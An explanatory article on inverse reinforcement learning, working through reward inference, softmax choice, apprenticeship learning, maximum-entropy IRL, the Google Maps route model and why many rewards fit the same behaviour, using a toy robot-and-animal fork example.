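# Inferring other agents' rewards with inverse reinforcement learning, and acting on the estimates when a new kind of agent appears

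## What does it mean to infer another agent's reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is pursuing from what it does. An observer watches another agent, such as a driver, a mouse or a robot, and looks for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state, for how good it is for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function, and a machine learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a crowded motorway. To merge safely, the car needs some idea of how the driver already in the lane trades speed against safety. Nobody has written that trade-off down, but IRL tries to infer it from recordings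 of earlier merges.

Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave methods for solving it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ng and Russell's abstract gives two uses: learning a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is an example of the second use. It inferred rewards from 159 sequences of behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, in mice that wandered round an arena with no explicit reward. It then compared the inferred rewards with the animals' dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals about reward. The correlation was around 0.3, which shows some agreement but is far from enough to establish what a mouse wants.

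Economists worked on this problem first. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both IRL and the older field, dynamic discrete choice, which Rust helped found. In 1987 he extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to people who make repeated choices and look ahead. Both fields are related to revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) distinguishes IRL, which deals with long sequences of decisions, from work on eliciting preferences, which mostly deals with single ones.

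### The parts of the problem

Suppose a robot meets an unfamiliar animal at a fork in a corridor. One branch leads to a charger and the other to a cushion. The animal takes one branch, and the encounter ends.

Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov decision process. A state *s* is a situation the agent can be in, such as standing at the fork, and an action *a* is something it can do there. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. An agent that heads for the cushion on a dry floor reaches it with probability 1, but on a slippery floor the probability might be 0.9. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes future rewards count less by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 that arrives in ten steps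 counts as about 0.70 now.

The agent's way of behaving is its policy, π(a | s), the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that an agent following it can expect to collect from a given state onwards:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

It helps to have a value for single actions too. Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* now plus the discounted value of whatever follows:

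Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum running over the possible next states s′.

Nothing follows the choice at the fork, so Q is the reward of the place the animal picks. In the general model, Q also equals the immediate reward when the discount factor is 0. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that this case is McFadden's one-off choice model.

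Reinforcement learning finds a policy given a known reward R. In IRL, the observer instead infers R from the policy or, more often, from a finite record of states and actions. Most methods also assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, which is harmless for the fork but not for a motorway.

### Choosing the better option most of the time

Real agents are not perfectly consistent. If the observer assumed that the animal always takes the better branch, a single odd choice would rule out a reward function for good. The standard remedy is softmax choice, in which better actions are more likely but none is impossible:

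π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum running over all available actions *b*.

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action almost every time. Now give the robot three guesses about the animal, with β = 1:

| Candidate reward | Charger | Cushion | Chance of choosing the cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the same as the robot's own) | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
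| B | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| C (both places are bad) | −5 | −3 | 0.88 |

For A, the probability of choosing the option other than the cushion is e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 1 / 8.39, or 0.12. With β = 0.5 it would be 0.27, and with β = 3 about 0.002. B and C give the same probability because the formula depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards, and both give the cushion 2 more than the other option. The central difficulty of the field is that different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

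Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential from the assumption that the odds between two actions depend only on the gap in their values, whatever other actions are available. With three actions, the odds of the first against the third must equal the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third. Adding two gaps must therefore multiply the odds, and if better actions must also be likelier, only an exponential satisfies both requirements. The argument needs at least three actions, because with two, any increasing curve meets them. The fork by itself could therefore never show whether softmax is the right model for this animal.

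The condition also fails predictably when options resemble each other. If a second, identical cushion is placed beside the first, the formula gives the animal a 0.21 chance of ending up on a cushion under reward A, up from 0.12, even though the animal gains nothing from the second cushion. An observer who is careless about what counts as a separate option will misjudge the reward.

Two models explain the randomness in an agent's choices. In the economists' model, the agent always does what is best for it, but its payoffs include a temporary shock that the observer can't see. In the model common in machine learning, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that both models lead to the same policy when the shocks and the bonus are suitably scaled, so an observer who sees only states and actions can't distinguish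 them. The difference still matters to anyone who cares about the animal. If a B animal walks to the charger, the economists' model implies that it wanted the charger just then, whereas many users of softmax would call the same walk a mistake.

Choices alone can't separate the size of β from the scale of the rewards: rewards of 4 and 0 with β = 0.5 produce exactly the same behaviour as rewards of 2 and 0 with β = 1. *Efficient Inference* handles this in the usual way, by fixing β at 1 and reading rewards in those units. Softmax also describes an agent that knows what it wants but is imperfect at getting it, so it doesn't cover an agent that is still learning what it wants, as an animal that has never seen a charger may well be. To cover learning, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds a separate assumption that the agent's estimates of its own rewards improve with time.

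### What the estimate is for

How good the estimate has to be depends on what the observer wants to do with it.

Copying an agent requires knowing the least about its reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), the learner performs close to the expert as measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. A robot built to behave like the animal at this fork would do equally well with B or C.

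Predicting behavior in new circumstances is more demanding, because the estimate has to hold in situations nobody has observed. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data can't show what buyers would do if it fell. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by estimating car owners' preferences from choices made under the high tax, then computing what the same people would do under other rates. In the fork example, the comparable test would be to add a door out of the corridor, worth 0 to the animal. A B animal would mostly stay for the cushion and a C animal would mostly leave, so an observer who had mistaken one for the other would usually predict the wrong choice.

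Taking the other agent's interests into account also requires knowing how good or bad things are for it. The Danish study needed this too, since it found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off. A model that only summarises behaviour can't support that finding. Suppose the robot has to decide whether to lead the animal to the fork, and staying away is worth 0 to the animal. An animal with reward B can expect 1.76 from the visit and one with reward C can expect −3.24, even though the two behave identically once they get there. To weigh the animal's reward against its own, the robot would also need both on a common scale, which watching choices does not provide.

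An agent can predict another agent without caring about it at all. One application in Arora and Doshi's survey is a robot that learns the preferences of patrolling guards in order to slip past them. Inference can also help the people whose preferences are inferred. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps estimated from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

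### Why a reward may carry over when a copied policy does not

Inferring the reward can be worth the extra work even if one only wants the behaviour, because a policy fits one particular environment. Suppose the animal reached the cushion by turning left, and someone then swaps the cushion and the charger. A copied policy still turns left 88 times in 100, now towards the charger. Reward B still assigns 2 to the cushion, so recomputing the behaviour from it sends the animal right. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argued when he introduced IRL that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward unchanged.

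Rawat and Rust describe a well-known 2018 demonstration in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, while one that could use a learned reward developed a new crawling gait. The reward-learning method's guarantee holds only when the reward depends on the state alone and the environment is deterministic.

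The advantage is not automatic. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 100 demonstrations each in small artificial worlds with 20 states and five actions. They then tested the results in 1,000 worlds with the same reward but new transition probabilities. The figures give the worst shortfall against the expert, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the "evenly varied" training sets, every world differed from the others to a similar degree. In the "unevenly varied" sets, some worlds were near-duplicates and others were outliers.

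| What the method learned | Evenly varied training worlds | Unevenly varied training worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copied from one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward inferred from one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied across varied worlds | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward inferred from worlds the learner chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With only one world to learn from, inferring the reward did slightly worse than copying the expert. Variety in the training worlds explains much of the improvement further down, at least where the variation was even, since copying improved there too. Inferring the reward did clearly better than copying when the learner could choose which worlds to see the expert in. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a theoretical reason for the poor result with a single world. It proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour,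 a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities comes with no guarantee under another, even a very similar one. So "may carry over" is about as strong as the claim should be, and an observer who has seen an animal in only one corridor is in the same weak position as the learner with one world.

### Before the first observation

The robot at the fork is even worse off because it has seen nothing, but it can still assign probabilities to A, B and C. Its probabilities before watching the animal are its prior, and those after watching are its posterior. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach to IRL in 2007. Its advantage is that it keeps several possible rewards under consideration, while other methods settle on one.

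At the first meeting, the robot has not seen the animal act, so its predictions depend entirely on its prior. A robot that gives the three candidates equal odds expects the animal to take the cushion with probability 0.63. A robot that assumes the animal is like itself assigns all its probability to A, expects the animal to take the cushion with probability 0.12, and might give up the charger to an animal that has no use for it. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman proposed in 2019 that an agent should start from its own reward and correct the guess by watching. The robot could also base its prior on rewards learned from other, familiar animals.

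## How does Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning work?

Apprenticeship learning means learning a task by watching an expert perform it. Before 2004, most programs that did this fitted a policy directly to the expert's recorded actions. Abbeel and Ng instead estimated a reward function, using IRL as one step in a loop. Their learner needs demonstrations, a model of the environment and a list of things the expert might care about, but no prior guess about the expert's reward.

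Abbeel and Ng used driving to illustrate why apprenticeship learning is useful. A driver weighs speed against following distance, keeps away from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither was confident that they could write down how much each of these things should count. They added that calling a driver's true reward "personal happiness" doesn't help a program that has to compute it from the state of the road. In practice, engineers often adjusted a reward function by hand until the machine behaved as they wanted.

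### Rewards made of features

The method assumes that the observer knows what might matter to the expert but not how much. Each item on the list is a feature, φᵢ(s), a number between 0 and 1 that describes the state. One feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise. With k features, the reward is a weighted sum:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … , with one term for each of the k features.

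The observer doesn't know the weights w. They may be negative, but their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. Rewards here depend only on the state, though the method works just as well with features of state-action pairs.

Since the weights stay the same at every step, they can come outside the sum in the value of a policy π:

V(π) = E[ w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + … ] = w·μ(π).

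The vector μ(π) holds the feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that an agent following π can expect to collect. For example, if a feature equals 1 whenever a car is in the right-hand lane and γ = 0.9, a car that stays in that lane forever collects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The observer can estimate the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over demonstrations, without knowing w.

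Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then, for any allowed weights,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖
≤ 1 × ε.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first line holds because the product w·x cannot exceed the length of w times the length of x. The second holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 also have length at most 1. So the learner's value is within ε of the expert's, whatever the expert's weights are. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches this as the answer to the ambiguity of rewards, although it only lets the learner avoid having to resolve the ambiguity.

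The result does depend on having the right list of features. If the features miss part of the reward, the learner's extra loss is at most proportional to the largest amount they miss in any state, so a small omission does limited harm. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) object that it is unrealistic to require the observer to know the features exactly, including their scales. If a designer records a collision as 0.01 instead of 1, the true weight on collisions must be a hundred times larger to describe the same driver. That weight can exceed the limit on w, and then a mismatch in collisions that looks negligible may mean a large loss of reward.

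### Finding a policy that matches

The remaining problem is to find such a policy. Abbeel and Ng's first version, the max-margin method, runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin *t*.
3. If *t* is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use these weights as the reward and find the best policy for it by ordinary reinforcement learning.
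5. Work out the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2, the IRL step, searches for a reward that would explain why the expert behaves as it does and not in any of the ways the learner has tried. Step 4 then produces a policy that does as well as possible on that reward, so the next search usually must find a different reward. The calculation in step 2 is the same as in a support vector machine, a standard classification tool, with the expert's point on one side of a boundary and all the learner's points on the other.

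When the loop stops, the learner has a list of policies, and for every allowed w at least one of them comes within ε of the expert. Which one does so depends on w, which is unknown. A person can pick an acceptable policy from the list, or the learner can mix policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its policies' feature expectations, and some mixture of at most k + 1 policies comes within ε of the expert.

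The second version, the projection method, avoids the search for the widest margin. It keeps one running point, μ̄, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. In each round the weights are simply the difference between the expert and the running point, w = μ_E − μ̄. The learner finds the best policy for those weights, draws a straight line from μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations μ, and moves μ̄ to the point on the line closest to the expert:

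new μ̄ = μ̄ + c (μ − μ̄), where c = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / (μ − μ̄)·(μ − μ̄).

The fork in the corridor is small enough to work through by hand. The two features are a visit to the charger and a visit to the cushion, and we can leave out discounting because there is only one choice. This time the robot has watched the animal often and seen it choose the cushion three-quarters of the time, so μ_E = (0.25, 0.75). The robot's starting policy is to go to the charger every time, so its feature expectations are (1, 0).

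- The first weights are (0.25, 0.75) − (1, 0) = (−0.75, 0.75).
- The best policy for those weights is to take the cushion every time, which gives (0, 1).
- The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) runs in the direction (−1, 1), so c = (0.75 + 0.75) / (1 + 1) = 0.75.
- The new running point is (1, 0) + 0.75 × (−1, 1) = (0.25, 0.75), which is exactly μ_E.

The robot now matches the animal exactly by following "always charger" with probability 0.25 and "always cushion" with probability 0.75. But it has learned next to nothing about the reward. The weights are now μ_E − μ̄ = (0, 0), which make the reward zero everywhere, so all behaviour is equally good. The earlier weights, (−0.75, 0.75), don't explain the animal's behaviour either. Under them, that behaviour is worth 0.375, while always taking the cushion is worth 0.75.

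The max-margin method does no better here. In its second round, the widest margin is zero, and any weights that give the two places equal value achieve it, whether that value is positive, zero or negative.

### How many rounds and how many demonstrations?

Abbeel and Ng proved two theorems about the loop. By the first, both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

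rounds, where the O hides a constant factor. The proof shows that as long as the running point is further than ε from the expert, each round multiplies the distance by √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²) or less. With two features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that factor is 0.9975. The distance can start no higher than 14.1, and it takes about 1,060 such rounds to bring it down to 1. This is the worst case. The fork took one round, and Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30.

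The second theorem covers the demonstrations. In practice the observer has only an estimate of μ_E, from *m* recorded runs, or trajectories. To be within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ).

Half of the allowance ε covers errors in the estimate, and the other half covers the mismatch that remains when the loop stops. With two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 400 × ln 80, or about 1,753 trajectories.

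That is a lot of trajectories for a rough result, since no policy can collect a reward of more than 10 in this case and an error of 1 is a tenth of that maximum. Halving the error would take four times as many trajectories, about 7,000. Doubling the number of features from two to four has a smaller effect, raising the figure to about 4,060. An observer that has just met a new kind of agent will have far fewer recordings than this. However, the theorem gives a number that is always enough, and many problems need much less data.

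### The gridworld and the five drivers

For their first experiment, Abbeel and Ng built a grid of 128 by 128 squares and divided it into 64 regions, with one feature for each. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30 percent of its attempts failed and sent it in a random direction. For 64 features, the theorem calls for roughly 100,000 trajectories to get within a tenth of the largest possible total reward with 95 percent confidence, but the learner came close to the expert after only a few.

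Apprenticeship learning also needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions. One of those methods repeated the expert's action in each square and moved at random in squares the demonstrations didn't cover. Two others fitted a single rule of action to each region, which was too crude ever to reach the expert's level. The comparison somewhat favours IRL, because the IRL learner was given the transition probabilities, which the copying methods didn't use, and could plan through squares the expert had never visited.

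In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than everything else on the road, so sometimes it could avoid a collision only by leaving the road. The experiment used 15 features: five for the car's position (three lanes and the ground on either side) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng looked through the resulting policies and picked one for each style. The shares below are roughly shares of driving time.

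| Style | Collisions: teacher | Collisions: learner | Learned weight on collisions | Main position: teacher / learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoids collisions, prefers lanes further right | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 | Right lane, 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Nasty: hits as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | +0.234 | Right lane, 0.47 / 0.58 |
| Right lane, but leaves the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 | Right lane, 0.71 / 0.74 |
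| Off the road on the right, but returns to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | +0.108 | Off the road, 0.71 / 0.73 |
| Middle lane, ignores other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | +0.009 | Middle lane, 1.00 / 1.00 |

The learner picked up every driving style, including the dangerous ones. When taught the "nasty" style, it hit cars slightly more often than its teacher did. The method doesn't distinguish harmful aims from harmless ones, so whoever uses the estimate has to decide separately whether to serve the aim.

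The weights on collisions look sensible too. They are negative for the careful drivers, positive for the two that tried to hit other cars, and close to zero for the one that ignored other cars. Other weights are less convincing. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, but the learned weights were almost equal, at 0.0078 for the middle lane and 0.0077 for the left. Because a person had done the driving, there was also no true reward to compare the weights with, so Abbeel and Ng judged the results by watching the learned driving and comparing feature expectations.

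### What the guarantee is good for

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee helps an observer copy an agent, but not predict it in new circumstances or take its interests into account. They did not present their method as a way to find out what the expert wants. They wrote that it "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly", and that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights.

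It doesn't extend to prediction because it compares two policies in the same environment. It also doesn't help identify the animal's interests, since the robot's copy is equally perfect whether the animal likes both places or dislikes both.

More recent work on imitation has dropped the explicit reward. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) adjust the policy directly to shrink the difference between the expert's and the learner's features, the same difference that supplies the weights in the projection method. This avoids solving a whole reinforcement learning problem in every round. Their program also learns the features from data, which partly answers Neu and Szepesvári's complaint. It needs recordings only of states, so it could learn from a video without any record of the expert's actions. With one demonstration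 per task, it scored 16 percent higher on average than competing methods across ten simulated control tasks. This is good evidence that imitation doesn't need a reward estimate, but the method doesn't help an observer who wants the reward for other purposes.

### Doing better than a bad teacher

A learner that matches the expert also matches its faults. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's apprentice is certain to do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". They recast the problem as a game. The learner chooses a mixture of policies, an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst beside the expert, and the learner prepares for the worst case:

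v* = max over mixtures ψ of the min over weights w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

The opponent may not use negative weights, so the designer has to know in advance which features are good for the expert and which are bad, and define the bad ones so that higher values are better. The learner can then improve on the expert whenever some policy does better on every feature. The algorithm starts with equal weights and, after each round, shifts weight towards the features on which the learner trails the expert. The number of rounds it needs grows with ln k, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k.

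Syed and Schapire tested their method and the projection method on simulated drivers. One expert drove fast, didn't care about collisions, and had 1.1 of them per second. The projection method reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection method copied its rate of 2.23 collisions per second, while Syed and Schapire's method had none. Their method drove at medium speed and stayed on the road, exactly as it did in another test with no expert.

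Whether that is an improvement depends on what the driver wanted. If the second expert wanted to hit cars, the new policy does worse by that expert's own reward, because the algorithm followed the designer's assumption that collisions are bad over the evidence of the expert's behavior. This is a real danger for an observer facing an unfamiliar agent. When the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise listing it twice, once with its sign reversed. If the designer does this for every feature, the algorithm loses its advantage over the expert and goes back to mimicking the expert.

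### Maximum-entropy IRL

Feature matching doesn't determine a unique behaviour, just as it doesn't determine a unique reward. Suppose the animal passes the fork twice a day and still takes the cushion three times in four. The robot's mixture would send it to the charger twice on a quarter of the days and to the cushion twice on the rest. The animal might instead choose afresh on each pass. Both patterns average 0.5 visits a day to the charger and 1.5 to the cushion, so the counts don't distinguish them.

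Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the matter with a general principle. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature counts, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. The model then has no preference among paths beyond what the counts require. When actions have certain outcomes, the answer has a simple form:

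P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z,

where f is the path's total of each feature and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more so. To fit the weights, the program raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the model predicts, and lowers it in the opposite case. At the solution the two match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

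For a single choice at the fork, this is softmax choice with β = 1. If the agent chose the cushion three times as often as the charger, the cushion's estimated reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. This estimate is more informative than any the projection method could give, but it depends on the assumed form of the model. As always with softmax, the choices also determine only the difference between the rewards, not their individual values.

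On longer journeys, the model's predictions differ from those of a softmax that scores each action by the best route it leads to. For example, if a junction has a direct road and a second road that later splits in two, and all three routes are equally good, applying softmax at each junction predicts that half the drivers will take the direct road, while maximum entropy gives each route a third. According to Rawat and Rust, the 2008 version is biased towards risk when outcomes are uncertain, because it counts the environment's randomness as part of the agent's behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices.

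Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2008 maximum-entropy model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of location data and a road network of more than 300,000 segments. The reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips that the model had not seen, its most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's. Predicting the fastest route gave 72 percent, and the best rival IRL model gave 78. So most of the improvement over the fastest route came from inferring a reward, and little came from the principle of maximum entropy.

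Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) later proved a faster rate for maximum-entropy IRL with rewards that are linear in the features. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they show that the avoidable error in the learned distribution of trajectories shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, compared with 1/√n in earlier results. Ten times the data therefore cuts the bound on this error by 90 percent, compared with 68 percent before. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, but their measure ignores changes in the weights that don't affect behaviour. More data of the same kind still wouldn't show whether the animal likes being at the fork.

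### Google Maps

The route model in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. It represents the world's roads as a problem with 200 million states. The reward has 360 million parameters, nearly all of which are separate adjustments for individual road links. The algorithm generalises maximum-entropy IRL. It considers many possible routes for the first few steps and then assumes that the traveller takes the best one.

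In route planning, learning a reward has a clear practical advantage over learning a policy. A policy would have to cover every destination, and each poses a slightly different problem. The reward of a stretch of road stays the same wherever the traveller is going, so Google can compute it once, store it and run an ordinary route search for each request.

The reported gains of 16 percent for driving and 24 percent for two-wheelers are relative increases in how often the recommended route exactly matches the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the rate rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, so about half of all trips still differed from the recommendation at some point. There was no worldwide data for two-wheelers. How detailed the reward was mattered more than which of the better algorithms was used. In nine test cities, the same algorithm matched 45.5 percent of car trips with a simple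 linear reward and 50.3 percent with the largest reward, while the next-best algorithm matched 50.1 percent with a reward of that size.

Some of those 360 million numbers don't represent preferences in the ordinary sense. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map data wrongly marked as private because it has a gate. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly go through it. The model learned to send people that way by placing a large positive reward on the gated stretch. The recommendation is right, but the reward compensates for an error in the map, and an observer who took it for a fact about drivers would wrongly conclude that they especially like going through that gate.

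## Why does the same behaviour fit many different rewards?

The bonus that Google's model placed on the gated road in Nottingham fits the drivers' behaviour, but so would a corrected map with no bonus. More trips through the gate would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same trips. A reward is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would single it out, and rewards in IRL usually aren't identifiable. This is true even when the observer knows exactly what the agent does in every state.

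### When the agent always chooses the best action

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, where the observer knows the transition probabilities and the agent's whole policy, and knows that the policy is optimal. They asked which rewards could have produced that policy.

Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and call the action that the policy takes a₁. The agent collects the reward of its current state whatever it does there, so a₁ is best if it leads, on average, to the most valuable next states:

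Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state *s* and every other action *a*.

In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Songhwai Oh derives this inequality from the definition of an optimal policy. The values V depend on the reward in turn. Each state is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows, so V = R + γP₁V, where P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under the policy. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The condition on the reward is then

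(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every other action *a*.

Here Pₐ is the corresponding table for action *a*. A reward explains the policy exactly when it passes this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because both sides are then zero. Any other constant also passes, since an agent that receives 7 whatever it does has no reason to prefer a different policy. If two rewards pass, their sum does too.

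If an animal takes the cushion every time at the fork, any reward with R(cushion) ≥ R(charger) fits its behaviour. Rewards B and C both meet this condition, and so would a reward of 1,000 for the cushion and 0 for the charger. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that when rewards can depend on the action, any policy is optimal under a reward that is positive for the action the policy takes in each state and zero for every other action. The animal might therefore walk to the cushion only because it is rewarded for walking there.

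Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, their rule assigns 1 to the cushion and −1 to the charger. This rules out the zero reward, but nothing the animal did favours the chosen reward over B or C.

### Rescaling and potential shaping

Two kinds of change to a reward are safe in any environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes leave the best policy as it was. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one, because it multiplies the value of every policy by that number and keeps them in order. The other is potential shaping. It attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds the discounted difference in potential to the reward for each move:

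R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The reward here may also depend on s′, the state that the action leads to. Along any path, the additions cancel. Over the first two steps they come to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀),

and as the path goes on, discounting shrinks the leftover future term towards zero. The total changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so every policy keeps its place in the order.

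Suppose the animal has reward B and starts in the corridor, where it can walk to the fork or stay. Staying is worth 0, walking carries no penalty and γ is 0.9, so a trip to the cushion is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Now suppose the fork has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has 0. Arriving at the fork adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and leaving it by either branch subtracts 5. The charger is now worth −5 and the cushion −3, which are the rewards in C. The trip to the cushion is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3) = 1.8.

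So an observer who sees the animal walk willingly to the fork can't conclude that it likes what is there, because it may dislike both places and enjoy arriving. This is more plausible for a person than for an animal in a corridor. A person might enjoy being invited to parties but, once there, stand in the kitchen because it is the least bad option.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that rescaling and shaping are the only changes to the rewards guaranteed to preserve the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment. An observer who does know the environment can change the rewards in many more ways without changing the best policy, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all of them. One can choose any value for each state, then set the rewards so that the agent's best actions achieve exactly that value and every other action falls short, whether by a little or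 a lot. If the corridor had a third branch with a heater, an animal that always took the cushion might like the heater almost as much or find it unbearable.

### One free number for every state

An observer can learn more about rewards from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes than from one that never does. If the animal always takes the cushion, the observer learns only that the cushion is at least as good as the charger. If it takes the cushion 88 times in 100, softmax choice with β = 1 implies that the cushion's reward is higher by about 2. The observer can therefore use how often an agent makes a mistake to estimate how much reward it loses by making it, provided that the agent really follows softmax.

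Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains unknown about such an agent. Theirs earns a bonus for keeping its choices spread out, and a number λ sets the size of the bonus and plays the part of 1/β. Its policy is

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − v(s)) / λ ),

where v(s) is the value of being in state *s*, including future bonuses. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − v(s). Since Q is the immediate reward f(s, a) plus the discounted value of the next state, one can solve for the reward:

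f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s).

Their first theorem is that v can be anything. For any policy π that gives every action some chance, and any choice of a number for each state, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces π and makes those numbers the values of the states. The observer can learn π from a long enough record, by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, but this does not narrow down v.

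Counting unknowns also shows that many rewards fit the same behaviour. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function consists of *n* × *k* numbers. The policy has only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent probabilities, since those in each state must add up to 1, so *n* of the reward numbers remain free. Abbeel and Ng's grid had 16,384 squares and four moves. If each move in each square had its own reward, perfect knowledge of the policy would still leave 16,384 of the 65,536 numbers undetermined.

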